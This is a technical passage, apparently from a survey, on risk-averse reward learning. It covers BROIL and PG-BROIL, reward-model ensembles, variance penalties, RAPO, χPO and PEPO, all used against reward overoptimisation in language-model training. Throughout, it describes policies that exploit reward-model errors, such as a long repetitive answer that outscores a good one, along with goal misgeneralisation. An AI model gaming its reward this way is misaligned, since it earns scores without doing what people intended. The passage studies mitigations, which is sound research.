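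This is the absolute form. In the demonstrator-relative form, vᵢ is the policy's return minus the demonstrator's return under the same hypothesis. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the demonstrator's return is the same weighted sum of the features' discounted totals in the demonstrations, so the program doesn't need the demonstrator's full policy. Changing the reference point can change which policy has the best CVaR. If a person had demonstrated the mixed route, the relative CVaR over the worst 20 percent would be 0 for the mixed route and −6 for both the shortcut and the detour. At λ = 0, the program would then choose the mixed route instead of the detour.

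Solving the program took about two minutes on an ordinary laptop for a grid with 3,600 states. Brown and colleagues mention that an earlier method took two hours on a similar grid, but that method solved a different problem, CVaR over chance events under a known reward.

### Machine parts and red cells

Brown and colleagues tested BROIL on the ageing factory machine and the grid of white and red cells. The factory problem had no demonstrations, so they sampled 2,000 rewards from a prior that used a normal distribution for the cost of replacing parts and a long-tailed gamma distribution for the cost of doing nothing.

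The λ = 0 policy replaced parts at the middle stages only some of the time, which spreads risk as a diversified portfolio does. Suppose replacing parts and doing nothing each have an independent 10 percent chance of being worth −10 under the true reward, and are otherwise worth 0. The CVaR over the worst 10 percent is −10 for either policy alone. A policy with visit frequencies halfway between them loses 10 if both are bad, a 1 percent chance, and loses 5 if only one is bad, so its CVaR is −5.5.

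On the grid, the relative form avoided red cells only when λ was low. As λ rose, it avoided them less, and at λ = 1 it took the shortcut that was best for the mean reward. The absolute form cut through a red cell. It also departed from the demonstration in one white cell, because the posterior allowed for mistakes by the demonstrator. When Brown and colleagues assumed a more skilled demonstrator, the absolute form matched all the demonstrated actions.

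They compared these policies with two older methods. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning matches the demonstrator's feature totals but otherwise acts as randomly as possible, so its robot sometimes crossed red cells or walked away from the exit. LPAL guards against the worst possible feature weights, including ones that contradict the demonstration. Its robot avoided red cells but did not always reach the exit quickly. Measured relative to the demonstrator, both methods had a lower average and a lower CVaR than BROIL, but BROIL had an advantage because its program maximises these two scores. The test had no true reward, so it shows how much the other methods lose on BROIL's criterion, but not whether the demonstrator would prefer BROIL's route.

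### PG-BROIL

A linear program needs a finite list of states and the probability of every transition. A robot arm's joint angles vary continuously, and nobody knows exactly how the arm will respond to a command. Javed and colleagues therefore developed PG-BROIL, which trains a neural network policy to optimize the same blend of average and CVaR.

Their method builds on policy gradients, a standard family of training methods. The policy tries out actions, and training makes an action more probable if it led to a higher return than usual from that state. The difference from the usual return is the action's advantage. PG-BROIL repeats these steps:

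1. It runs the current policy and records the trajectories.
2. It scores the same trajectories under every reward hypothesis, which gives an estimated return vᵢ for each.
3. It finds the cut-off σ in the CVaR formula. The formula is a series of straight segments that meet at the returns vᵢ, so the algorithm only has to try those values.
4. It calculates a combined advantage for every recorded action and updates the policy in the usual way.

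If Aᵢ is an action's advantage under hypothesis i, the combined advantage is

Σ pᵢ · kᵢ · Aᵢ,

where kᵢ = λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α) if vᵢ ≤ σ, and kᵢ = λ otherwise.

Suppose the robot always takes the shortcut at first, and the designer chooses λ = 0.5 and CVaR over the worst 10 percent. Only C is in the tail, so its multiplier is 0.5 + 0.5/0.1 = 5.5. The weights pᵢkᵢ are 0.30 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.55 for C, so C has more than half the influence on the update despite its probability of only 10 percent. With these weights, the shortcut is worth −7.1, the mixed route −0.6 and the detour 1, so training moves the policy away from the shortcut.

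With λ = 1, the method is ordinary training on the mean reward. Otherwise, each update is like training on a weighted average of the hypotheses, with weights that change as the policy improves. The method needs extra computing time to score each trajectory many times, but the robot doesn't have to collect extra trajectories.

The formula for kᵢ is inaccurate when a few hypotheses each have a large probability. For the shortcut and CVaR over the worst 20 percent, the cut-off falls at B's return. Only 0.1 of B's probability of 0.3 belongs in the tail, where it makes up half the total. The formula counts all 0.3, so B gets three times its proper weight in the CVaR term. The error is small with many equally probable samples. Otherwise, a developer should scale down the weight of the hypothesis at the cut-off.

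### A bonus that is usually positive

Javed and colleagues first tested PG-BROIL on problems where they specified the reward distribution themselves. In one, a small robot called a pointmass moves towards a goal and loses points in proportion to its squared distance from the goal. It can save time by crossing a grey region, where it receives an uncertain bonus b.

| Bonus b | −500 | −40 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
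|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

(The paper's equation subtracts b, but its text describes crossing as favourable on average, which is true only if b is a bonus.) The mean is −25 − 2 + 0 + 12 + 20 = +5, so a robot that maximises the average has two reasons to cross. But the worst 10 percent averages (−500 − 40)/2 = −270. The experiment used the worst 4 percent, which is all the −500 case.

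With a high λ, the robot went straight through the grey region. At λ = 0.45 it partly avoided the region, and at low values it took a longer path almost entirely outside it. Lowering λ reduced the average return and raised the CVaR, as intended, until λ came close to zero. The policy trained with λ = 0 was worse on both measures than the one trained with λ = 0.2. An exact optimiser could not produce this result, because its λ = 0 policy would have the highest CVaR.

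Javed and colleagues suspect that the sharp cut-off causes this instability. When λ = 0, hypotheses outside the tail have no influence, and a small change in the estimated returns can change which hypotheses are in it. They also tried the entropic risk measure, which replaces the cut-off with smooth weights proportional to pᵢ · exp(−a · vᵢ), where a sets the degree of caution. For the shortcut, a = 0.1 would give C 66 percent of the weight. The results were similar to CVaR's, so the cut-off may not be the main cause. Training could be unstable even with smooth weights if they focus on one or two hypotheses.

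### Learning from three or five comparisons

In the other experiments, Javed and colleagues started from comparisons of demonstrations and used Bayesian REX to sample reward hypotheses from the posterior. They then compared PG-BROIL with training on the mean reward, training on the most likely reward, and three methods that imitate demonstrations directly.

In TrashBot, a simulated robot should collect rubbish in a white area and stay out of the surrounding grey area. It learned from three comparisons between runs that one of the researchers had steered. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm should reach a target. It learned from five comparisons, none of which included a run that entered a red region. In later tests this region sometimes lay between the arm and the target, which posed the same difficulty as the unfamiliar ground on the shortcut. The table gives averages per test run.

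| Measure | PG-BROIL | Mean reward | Likeliest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrashBot: pieces collected | 8.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| TrashBot: steps in the grey area | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Reacher: steps in the red region | 1.7 | 13.5 | 28.4 |
| Reacher: steps at the target | 102.0 | 94.5 | 16.8 |

Surprisingly, the cautious robot in TrashBot collected over five times as much rubbish as one that maximised the mean reward. The demonstrations did not show whether people valued collecting rubbish or just liked the robot to stay on white. The mean reward gave rubbish and white about equal weight, so the robot could score well by wandering around the white area. But under some hypotheses, being on white had a negative weight. A policy that also had to do well under those hypotheses could not rely on staying there, so it collected rubbish.

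The hedge was mild. The posterior had 20 samples, so the worst 5 percent was a single hypothesis. At λ = 0.8, that hypothesis had 24 percent of the weight and each of the others had 4 percent.

The TrashBot result is also the best supported of these, with ten training runs from different random seeds. The best imitation method, which copied the demonstrated actions, collected 3.4 pieces. Another imitation method, GAIL, collected 3.3 with 82 times as much practice. The figure for the grey area is less certain, because another comparison in the appendix lists 2.0 steps there for PG-BROIL instead of 0.1.

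The Reacher experiment used only three seeds. PG-BROIL spent slightly more steps at the target, but this difference means little because the standard deviation was about 60 steps. PG-BROIL avoided the red region because the sampled reward weights for that region ranged from −1 to +1. The arms trained on the mean or the most likely reward often entered it, because both rewards gave it a positive weight.

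The third task was the Atari game Boxing, again with three seeds. The reward's three features were hitting the opponent, getting hit and keeping away. PG-BROIL's policy landed 23.9 more punches than it took, with a standard deviation of 13.5. For the other methods, this difference ranged from −15.0 to 1.7. The mean and most likely rewards put so much weight on landing punches that policies trained on them stayed close to the opponent despite the risk of being hit.

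The choice of λ is a weakness in all three experiments. Javed and colleagues used 0.8 for TrashBot, 0.15 for Reacher and 0.3 for Boxing, and for TrashBot and Boxing they reported the value that worked best. A real designer can't pick the best value without knowing the true reward. The TrashBot lead is probably too large to come from this selection alone, but a designer who used Reacher's 0.15 there might have done much worse. They also found that λ had little or no effect on behaviour unless CVaR covered less than the worst 20 percent.

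### Related methods from 2025 and 2026

*Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) applies a similar tail cut-off to uncertainty in the environment's dynamics rather than in the reward. It draws possible environments from a posterior, estimates the loss in each and updates the policy using the worst ones. Visit frequencies differ between environments, so the algorithm has to estimate them separately for each sampled environment. PG-BROIL doesn't need separate estimates because its hypotheses differ only in their rewards.

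Researchers have also extended minimax regret from planning to deep reinforcement learning. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies agents that learn the wrong goal because it coincides with the right one in most training levels. An adversary chooses levels where the agent has high regret, which tend to be those where the two goals conflict. In a game about a mouse and cheese, the goals conflicted in 1 percent of the original levels. Agents trained on randomly drawn levels learned the wrong goal, but agents trained with any version of the adversarial method did not. The adversary needs the true reward to measure regret, so the method helps when the designer has the right reward but the training levels do not make it clear to the agent.

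PG-BROIL needs a posterior, which a designer with a single hand-written proxy may not have. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, ask only how strongly the proxy correlates with the true reward in the situations that a reference policy visits. Their method then maximises the worst-case return over all rewards with that correlation, c. If we scale every reward to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under the reference policy, the worst case is

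c · P − √(1 − c²) · √(χ² − P²).

Here P is the new policy's average proxy reward. The χ² term measures how much the new policy's visit frequencies differ from the reference policy's. It is the average of (new frequency / reference frequency − 1)² over the reference policy's visits.

For example, suppose the reference policy chooses equally among four actions with proxy rewards of 1, 1, −1 and −1, and c = 0.4. A policy that always takes the first action has P = 1 and χ² = 3, so its worst case is 0.4 − 0.917 × 1.414 = −0.90. A policy that splits evenly between the first two actions also has P = 1, but its χ² is 1, so its worst case is 0.4. The two actions have the same proxy reward, so taking only the first doesn't increase P, but it does leave the policy worse off if the first action's true reward is lower than the second's.

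An earlier method, ORPO, penalises √χ², so it also penalises the even split. Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on five tasks, including traffic control, pandemic policy and training a language model, with five seeds each. The new method's policies had better worst-case returns, as one would expect of a method that maximises them. In a more informative test, the researchers scored the traffic and pandemic policies under 1,000 randomly drawn rewards at each of several correlations. The new method had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. Some of its advantage came from better estimates of the visit frequencies, since ORPO's worst-case returns also improved when they gave it the same estimator.

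The designer still has to choose c and has no principled way to do so. Liu and colleagues tried several values for each task and chose the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. They kept 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for blood glucose control. But changing c also changes which rewards the worst case covers, so a better worst-case return does not show that a value of c is closer to the truth.

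## Penalising uncertain rewards when training language models

PG-BROIL scores the current policy under every reward hypothesis before each update. Most methods for language models are simpler. They keep the usual training algorithm and change only the score it receives, lowering a response's score when the reward models' estimates for it are uncertain. The developer has to choose the size of this penalty.

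### Three ways to combine an ensemble

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the scores of several reward models into one:

- **Mean:** the average score.
- **Minimum:** the lowest score.
- **Variance penalty:** the average score minus λ times the variance of the scores.

Suppose five reward models give one response scores of 3, 3, 3, 3 and −1, and all give another response a 2. The mean rule ranks the first response higher, by 2.2 to 2. The minimum rule ranks the second higher, by 2 to −1. The variance penalty with λ = 0.5 also ranks the second higher, because it lowers the first response's score to 2.2 − 0.5 × 2.56 = 0.92 and leaves the second's at 2.

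The minimum rule is more cautious than the worst-case criterion for whole policies. Suppose one reward model scores response A 4 and response B 0, and another does the reverse. A policy that produces each response half the time averages 2 under either model, so its worst-case score is 2. The minimum rule scores both responses 0, so the same policy averages 0, even though neither model scores both responses that low.

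### The early experiments

Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and most of the proxies had 44 million. Each ensemble had five proxies, trained on the same 46,000 prompts with different random seeds. In half of the experiments, the researchers flipped 25 percent of the labels to simulate disagreement between annotators.

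With best-of-n sampling, all three rules raised the final gold reward over a single proxy by about 30 percent with clean labels and about 75 percent with noisy ones. With the minimum rule or the variance penalty, the gold reward never fell, even with 12,500 responses to choose from. It did fall with the mean rule when the labels were noisy, because averaging only dilutes one model's large overestimate.

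The researchers also trained policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this purpose at the time. The minimum rule and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation, but stopped it only when the researchers added a KL penalty. A KL coefficient of 0.01 was enough and barely lowered the gold reward. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold reward considerably. The comparison makes all the methods look somewhat better than they would in practice, because the researchers chose each one's KL coefficient by its final gold reward, which a real developer can't see.

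Five complete reward models take up a lot of memory, so *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three separate models with one model that has three output heads. Training against the three-headed model also reduced the overoptimisation seen with a single reward model.

### One formula behind the rules

Coste and colleagues offered the three rules as heuristics. In June 2026, Hahami and colleagues derived all three from one formula. They imagine an adversary who changes the probabilities of a response's possible scores to make the response look bad. Let p be the original probabilities and Q the adversary's. The adversary pays β for each unit of KL divergence between them, so the effective reward is

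min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }.

The adversary's best choice is to make Q proportional to p · exp(−r/β), which shifts probability towards the low scores. The logarithm of Q/p is then −r/β − ln E_p[exp(−r/β)]. Averaging this under Q and multiplying by β gives a cost of −E_Q[r] − β · ln E_p[exp(−r/β)]. The two E_Q[r] terms cancel, which leaves

effective reward = −β · ln E_p[exp(−r/β)].

This is the entropic risk measure that Javed and colleagues tried on whole policies, applied here to one response at a time. For the scores 3, 3, 3, 3 and −1 with β = 1, the adversary raises the probability of −1 from 20 to 93 percent. This lowers the average score from 2.2 to −0.73. Adding the adversary's penalty of 1.27 for changing the probabilities gives an effective reward of 0.54.

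When β is very large, the adversary can't afford to change anything and the formula gives the mean. When β is close to zero, changes are almost free and it gives the minimum. Between these extremes, we can expand the formula as a series:

mean − variance / (2β) + further terms for skew and heavier tails.

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the further terms are zero, so the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β) is exact. The table applies both versions to the five scores, using their sample variance of 3.2.

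| β | Exact formula | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.04 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −4.20 |
| 0.05 | −0.92 | −29.80 |

For any β below 0.5, the approximation falls below −1, which is lower than any score the reward models gave. The close match at β = 1 is also partly luck. The approximation uses the sample variance, which divides by four instead of five to correct for the small sample. The exact formula treats the five scores as the whole distribution, which has a variance of 2.56. With that variance, the approximation would be 0.92.

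Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation as a default, because a handful of scores is too few to estimate the further terms. But five scores are hardly enough to estimate the variance either. If the scores are normally distributed, the standard error of the variance estimate is 71 percent of the true variance. If the true variance is 1, the estimate will be below 0.12 or above 2.8 about one time in twenty. With 20 reward models, the standard error is still 32 percent of the true variance.

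Choosing β is also difficult. Hahami and colleagues set it equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty, so λ does not need tuning. With the coefficient of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used in their PPO runs, λ would be 50, but they found that 0.5 worked best in best-of-n sampling. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that β and the KL coefficient do different jobs and need not be equal. A developer who sets them separately needs another way to choose how cautious to be.

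The derivation shows when each rule is reasonable. The mean is enough if a strong KL penalty already keeps the policy close to the reference policy. The variance penalty suits scores whose distribution has a single, roughly symmetric peak. The minimum suits reward models that could be wrong by almost any amount, and it discards the scores from all the other models.

### The optimistic twin

Reversing the signs gives β · ln E_p[exp(r/β)], which is always at least as high as the mean and equals 2.78 for the five scores with β = 1. Hahami and colleagues derive it by treating success as a random event whose probability is proportional to exp(r/β), then using Bayes' rule to find which responses are likely given success. A response with uncertain quality has a better chance of being outstanding, so it gets a bonus.

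They call this the Bayesian-optimal use of an uncertain reward model when robustness is no concern, but that holds only under their assumption about success. If the aim is the highest average reward after the KL penalty, the right score is the mean, as the section on averaging showed. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to give the response with the five scores or one whose reward is known to be 2.5. With β = 1, training on the mean produces the response with the known reward 57 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for the optimistic formula and 88 percent for the pessimistic one. Training on the optimistic formula gives a lower average reward than training on the mean, so someone who merely isn't worried about risk should use the mean.

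### Dividing by the variance

Banerjee and colleagues found that their ten reward models disagreed much more about some responses than others. In the October 2026 revision of their paper, they divide the reward by its variance, instead of subtracting the variance from it, to minimise the chance that training leaves the policy worse than the reference policy.

They assume that each score equals the true reward plus a normally distributed error. Training may make only a small change to the policy, within a limit on a weighted sum of the squared changes in probability. The theorem says which weights give the lowest chance of a loss: the variances of the scores. A change in the probability of an uncertain response then uses up more of the allowance. If the errors are independent, the best update changes each response's probability in proportion to

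(score − c) / variance,

where c is the average score for the prompt, with each score weighted by one over its variance.

Suppose an update changes the probabilities in fixed proportions. Its estimated gain is normally distributed around its true gain, and the chance that the estimate has the wrong sign depends only on the true gain divided by the standard deviation. Investors face the same problem when they look for the highest return per unit of risk. For uncorrelated assets, the solution is to hold each in proportion to its excess return divided by its variance. The proportions in a real update depend on the noisy scores, but Banerjee and colleagues prove that the chance of a loss still takes the same form.

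Suppose response A has a score of 4 with a variance of 8, while B and C have scores of 2 and 1, each with a variance of 1. The table shows the direction of a small update when the limit treats all responses alike, except for the division in the last column.

| Response | Raw score | Variance penalty, λ = 0.1 | Division by variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.67 | +1.20 | +0.29 |
| B | −0.33 | −0.10 | +0.35 |
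| C | −1.33 | −1.10 | −0.65 |

Only division makes B more likely. A variance penalty further lowers the probability of a poor response whose reward is uncertain, while division leaves that probability close to its value under the reference policy. Division is therefore closer to Smith and Winkler's shrinkage than to pessimism, because it discounts weak evidence both for and against a response.

The theorem's assumptions are strong. The errors must average to zero, which excludes a flaw that all the reward models share, and their covariance must be known. The update must be small enough that no response's probability falls to zero, and for responses of ordinary length the permitted step is smaller than a computer can represent. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge this. Their practical method, risk-aware policy optimisation (RAPO), gives the divided scores to PPO with its usual KL penalty,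 a combination the theorem does not cover.

### Results for RAPO

The first test of RAPO used a problem that could be solved exactly, in which the policy chose among 16 ready-made responses to each of 512 prompts. When the reference policy strongly favoured some responses, standard training did worse than the reference policy in 31.8 percent of cases and RAPO did worse in 27.3 percent. The best possible rate was 23.4 percent.

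They then trained two language models with PPO, using one output head of a 20-head reward model as the reward and the other 19 to estimate the variance. The table shows how often the trained model's gold reward on 128 held-out prompts was no higher than the starting model's. The radius is the largest KL divergence allowed.

| Model and radius | Standard training | Variance penalty, λ = 0.1 | RAPO |
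|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, 0.5 | 0.155 | 0.157 | 0.148 |
| Pythia-1.4B, 8 | 0.378 | 0.372 | 0.247 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 0.5 | 0.277 | 0.267 | 0.070 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8 | 0.643 | 0.623 | 0.047 |

The advantage on Qwen is very large, much larger than in the exact test, but its precision is hard to judge. For Qwen, the appendix gives 20 samples in its text but between 60 and 69 in a table, and 0.643 does not correspond to a whole number of cases out of either 20 or 69. The measure also counts tiny and large improvements equally, so a method that barely improved the model would score very well.

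RAPO still outperformed standard training with smaller ensembles. At the widest radius, its failure rate on Qwen was 0.107 with ten heads and 0.145 with five, compared with 0.723 and 0.740 for standard training. Standard training also did worse with fewer heads, even though it doesn't use the variance, so a poorer variance estimate can't be the whole reason for RAPO's decline. In a simulation with known rewards, three ensemble members were too few to estimate the variance reliably. Dividing by their estimated variance led to a loss 5.2 percent of the time, compared with 3.4 percent when the variance was ignored and 0.8 percent when the true variance was used. If three scores happen to agree, the estimated variance is close to zero and the response gets far too much weight.

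### Why the variance penalty stopped helping

The variance penalty clearly helped in Coste and colleagues' experiments but made almost no difference in these. The two papers used the same gold reward model and some policies of the same size, so the different results probably come from how they built and used the ensembles.

Coste and colleagues subtracted the penalty from the mean score of five reward models, whereas Banerjee and colleagues subtracted it from the score of a single head. Part of the gain Coste and colleagues found came from averaging, since the mean without a penalty also beat a single reward model in best-of-n sampling. Using a single head excludes that part, which makes the comparison with RAPO fair because RAPO also used one head, but it doesn't test the penalty as Coste and colleagues applied it.

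The reward models also differed. The 20 heads shared one language model, learned from 9,691 human comparisons, and picked the preferred response in 58.6 percent of held-out pairs. The earlier proxies were separate models fine-tuned on the gold model's labels, with an accuracy of 60 to 75 percent. Heads that share a language model may also disagree too little for either rule to help.

The strength of the penalty also depends on the scale of the reward scores. If we double all the scores, the differences between them double but the variance quadruples. Banerjee and colleagues used λ = 0.1 because it was the best setting in the earlier work, but it may be far too weak for their own reward models. RAPO avoids this problem by rescaling its scores after the division.

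A stronger penalty would not necessarily have helped. In simulations with 50 possible responses, setting λ = 1 raised the chance of a loss from 16 to 29 percent. But the researchers drew the variances in these simulations independently of the true rewards, so the penalty pushed the policy away from good responses as often as bad ones. Subtracting the variance makes more sense if uncertain responses tend to be worse than their scores suggest, as they often are when a policy has found them by exploiting a reward model's errors. The choice between subtracting and dividing largely depends on how strong that tendency is, which neither paper measures.

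### Reweighting responses within a group

Many developers now use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) instead of PPO. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt, scores them, and calculates each response's advantage as its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. One wrong score therefore affects the advantages of the whole group. Pan and colleagues give an example with four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip. A good answer scores 8, and a long, repetitive one with a lot of bold text scores 20. The group's mean is 9, so the good answer has an advantage of −0.15 and the bad one has an advantage of +1.66.

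Their method, uncertainty-aware reward modelling (UARM), uses the conformal intervals described earlier. It converts the width of each response's interval into a noise variance, and subtracts the average noise variance from the variance of the group's scores to estimate how much the responses truly differ. This estimate is the signal variance. The new advantage is

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance) × (score − group mean) / √(signal variance).

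Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the repetitive answer and 1 for each of the others. The signal variance is then about 18, and the repetitive answer's advantage drops from 1.66 to 0.40. But the good answer's advantage also drops, from −0.15 to −0.22, because the formula still uses the ordinary mean, which the score of 20 has inflated. Weighting each score by one over its noise variance, as RAPO does, would lower the mean to 5.4 and give the good answer a positive advantage.

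The conversion from width to variance also looks wrong. For a normal distribution, a 90 percent interval is 2 × 1.645 standard deviations wide, but the paper divides the full width by only 1.645. This makes the noise variance four times too large, so the method is more cautious than intended.

The paper's abstract says that UARM reduces reward hacking, but Pan and colleagues leave the effect on trained policies to future work.

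### Blending the best guess with the lowest score

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, did train policies. Their objective is a blend, like BROIL's:

λ · (return under a best-guess reward) + (1 − λ) · (lowest return under any reward in the ensemble).

Their reward model has five heads, and each outputs a mean and a standard deviation. The best guess of a response's reward is the mean from the head with the smallest standard deviation. This is risky if a head can output a small standard deviation when its mean is wrong.

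They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with six values of λ and tested it on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic. After 800 steps, average accuracy was 2.42 percent higher with λ = 0.4 than with λ = 1, which is standard training, and 2.03 percent higher with λ = 0.6. At 200 steps, the gains were 0.99 and 1.40 percent. On a few tests, including one of grade-school mathematics, scores under standard training fell between steps 200 and 800. These benchmarks measure whether training damages a model's other abilities, but not whether people prefer its answers.

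Yan and colleagues also compared training on the lowest of the five scores with training on the highest. Using the lowest gave better results on 12 of 16 benchmarks. Using the highest led to faster progress at first on some tasks, then a gradual decline. The researchers suggest that missing one good way to answer does little harm because there are usually others, whereas a reward for a bad answer can lead the policy to give worse and worse answers.

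In another experiment, Yan and colleagues replaced the scores with random numbers. The model declined least with a constant reward, more with the lowest of five random scores, and most with a single random score. A constant reward does not favour any response, so the KL penalty eventually pulls the policy back to the reference policy. They argue that the minimum is safer than a single score because it varies less. For independent standard normal scores, the standard deviation is 1 for a single score and 0.67 for the lowest of five, but 0.45 for the mean of five. Their argument would therefore favour the mean when the scores are pure noise. The better reason for using the minimum is that it limits the damage done by scores that are wrongly high.

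### In what sense the KL penalty is already a hedge

Standard training contains a form of pessimism even with a single reward model. Suppose an adversary may lower the reward of each response y by an amount δ(y), or raise it if δ(y) is negative, as long as the average of exp(δ(y)/β) under the reference policy is at most 1. For any policy π, the lowest return the adversary can cause is exactly

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

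The worst reduction is δ(y) = β · ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)), which meets the limit because the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) under the reference policy is 1. The usual KL-penalised objective is therefore already the worst-case return over a set of rewards. If the true reward is in that set, the policy's true return is at least the penalised return.

The set depends on how rare a response is under the reference policy, not on what people have said about it. If a policy always gives a response that the reference policy gives with probability p, the penalty allows for an overestimate of β · ln(1/p), which is 9.2 points when p is 1 in 10,000 and β = 1. In the earlier example, where a bad response scored 20 points too high, the true reward lay outside the set, so the true return was −6.9, far below the penalised return of 1.2.

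Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove that this protection is too weak when the comparisons cover few of the possible responses. They measure coverage by

C(π) = the average, over the responses that π produces, of π(y) / π_ref(y).

A policy that samples only from the best tenth of the reference policy's responses has C = 10. One that always gives a response the reference policy gives once in 10,000 samples has C = 10,000. For methods with only a KL penalty, the number of comparisons needed for a good result grows with the largest C of any policy the method could choose, including absurd ones. A pessimistic method can do as well as a good policy using a number of comparisons that depends only on that policy's C. The policy it produces is also never much worse than the reference policy.

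### Pessimism without a separate reward model

Huang and colleagues obtain this guarantee by changing one line of DPO. Let ρ = π(y)/π_ref(y). DPO's implied reward is β · ln ρ. Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), replaces this with β · (ρ + ln ρ), which corresponds to supplementing the KL penalty with a penalty on the χ² divergence, which equals C − 1. A high reward then raises a response's probability roughly in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially.

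In the example with 10,000 responses, the combined penalty with the same β cuts the share of the overrated response from 69 to 0.09 percent, so the true return stays close to the reference policy's. But the penalty also suppresses rare responses that are good, because it can't distinguish them from overrated ones. If the response really had been worth +10, the return would have been 6.9 with only the KL penalty and less than 0.01 with the combined penalty.

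The guarantee assumes that comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model, that rewards are bounded, and that the responses people compared came from the reference policy. Huang and colleagues also show that a popular alternative, which adds ordinary supervised training to the DPO loss, lacks the guarantee unless the possible policies satisfy a convexity condition, which language models don't.

Developers often train on responses that other companies' models wrote, so they can't calculate how likely each response was to enter the dataset. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) introduces PEPO, an ensemble method that doesn't need these probabilities. PEPO splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains one DPO-style policy on each. After a correction that puts the policies' implied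 rewards on the same zero point, it makes the final probability of a response proportional to the lowest probability that any policy gives it.

Suppose one policy gives responses A, B and C with probabilities of 0.69, 0.30 and 0.01, and another gives them with probabilities of 0.01, 0.30 and 0.69. Ignoring the correction, the combination takes the lower probability for each response (0.01, 0.30 and 0.01) and rescales these to sum to one. It therefore gives B 94 percent of the time, although B was neither policy's most likely response. To sample from the combination, the system draws a response from one policy and accepts it with a probability equal to the lower value for that response divided by that policy's own value. In this example, the system needs about three draws per accepted response, and it would need more if the policies agreed less. A faster version combines the probabilities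 one token, or piece of text, at a time.

Barla and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, whose responses came from many models, and measured how often an automatic judge preferred the trained model to the starting one. The table gives each method's best result during training.

| Model | PEPO, token by token | χPO | DPO with supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
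| Mistral-7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

With ordinary DPO, the win rate rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped sharply. With PEPO, it rose and levelled off, as long as PEPO used at least three policies for Llama and two for the 7-billion-parameter models. Adding more policies than that made the results worse on Mistral, because each policy had less data to learn from.

The theory explains less of this success than the paper's title suggests. The proof treats every prompt and response as unrelated to the others, and its error bound grows with the number of prompts and the square of the number of responses. Even with 1,000 of each, a 95 percent guarantee would require 84 policies, but the experiments used two or three. PEPO also has to run every policy to generate an answer, and it doesn't produce a single model that a developer could train further.

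Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, adjust a DPO policy without retraining it. They give each response an interval, its estimated reward plus or minus κ, and optimise for the worst case. For any policy, the worst case is that every reward is at the bottom of its interval, so the best policy is the ordinary DPO policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(−κ/β) and normalised. With β = 1, the probability of a response with κ = 2, relative to one with κ = 0, falls to 14 percent of its original value.

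They calculate κ from a network in which each response is a point and each comparison is a link. Responses with few links to the rest have wide intervals. In a small grid world with uneven comparisons, their policy had a higher return than DPO (0.609 compared with 0.570) and 73 percent fewer safety violations.

This calculation requires a connected network of comparisons for each prompt, but a language model can write many responses that nobody has compared with any other. In their language experiment, the researchers instead used a measure of how ambiguous each prompt was. If that measure is the same for every response to a prompt, it cancels when the probabilities are normalised, and the policy does not change. Accuracy on held-out comparisons was 58 percent both before and after the adjustment.

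## Asking people instead of hedging

Lowering the score of behaviour whose reward is uncertain changes how a system acts but does not reduce the uncertainty. In many cases, asking someone would work better.

### What an answer is worth

If the robot with three routes knew which hypothesis was true, it would take the shortcut under A and B and the detour under C. Its average return would be 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 7.9. Without that knowledge, its best average is the shortcut's 5.8. The difference, 2.1 points a trip, is the value of information. Even a robot that has no dislike of risk and cares only about its average return would benefit, because the answer helps it choose a better route.

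The robot only needs to know whether C is true, because the same route is best under A and B. Asking "Is it C?" is therefore worth the full 2.1. Asking "Is it A?" is worth only 0.8. If the answer is no, B is three times as probable as C, and the best route is the mixed one, which then averages 1.5. Asking "Is it B?" is worth nothing, since the robot takes the shortcut whatever the answer.

The table compares the three questions on four measures. Information gain is the average reduction in uncertainty about the hypothesis, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

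| Question | Information gain | Rise in average return | Lowest maximum regret of a single route | Rise in CVaR over the worst 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it A? | 0.97 | 0.8 | Falls from 7 to 5 | 0 |
| Is it B? | 0.88 | 0 | Stays at 7 | 0 |
| Is it C? | 0.47 | 2.1 | Falls from 7 to 0 | 2.5 |

Information gain gives the most useful question the lowest score, because it counts doubts that don't affect the route. The other three measures give the highest score to the question about C. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses a tail-risk criterion of this kind to request demonstrations where the robot's policy could be losing the most.

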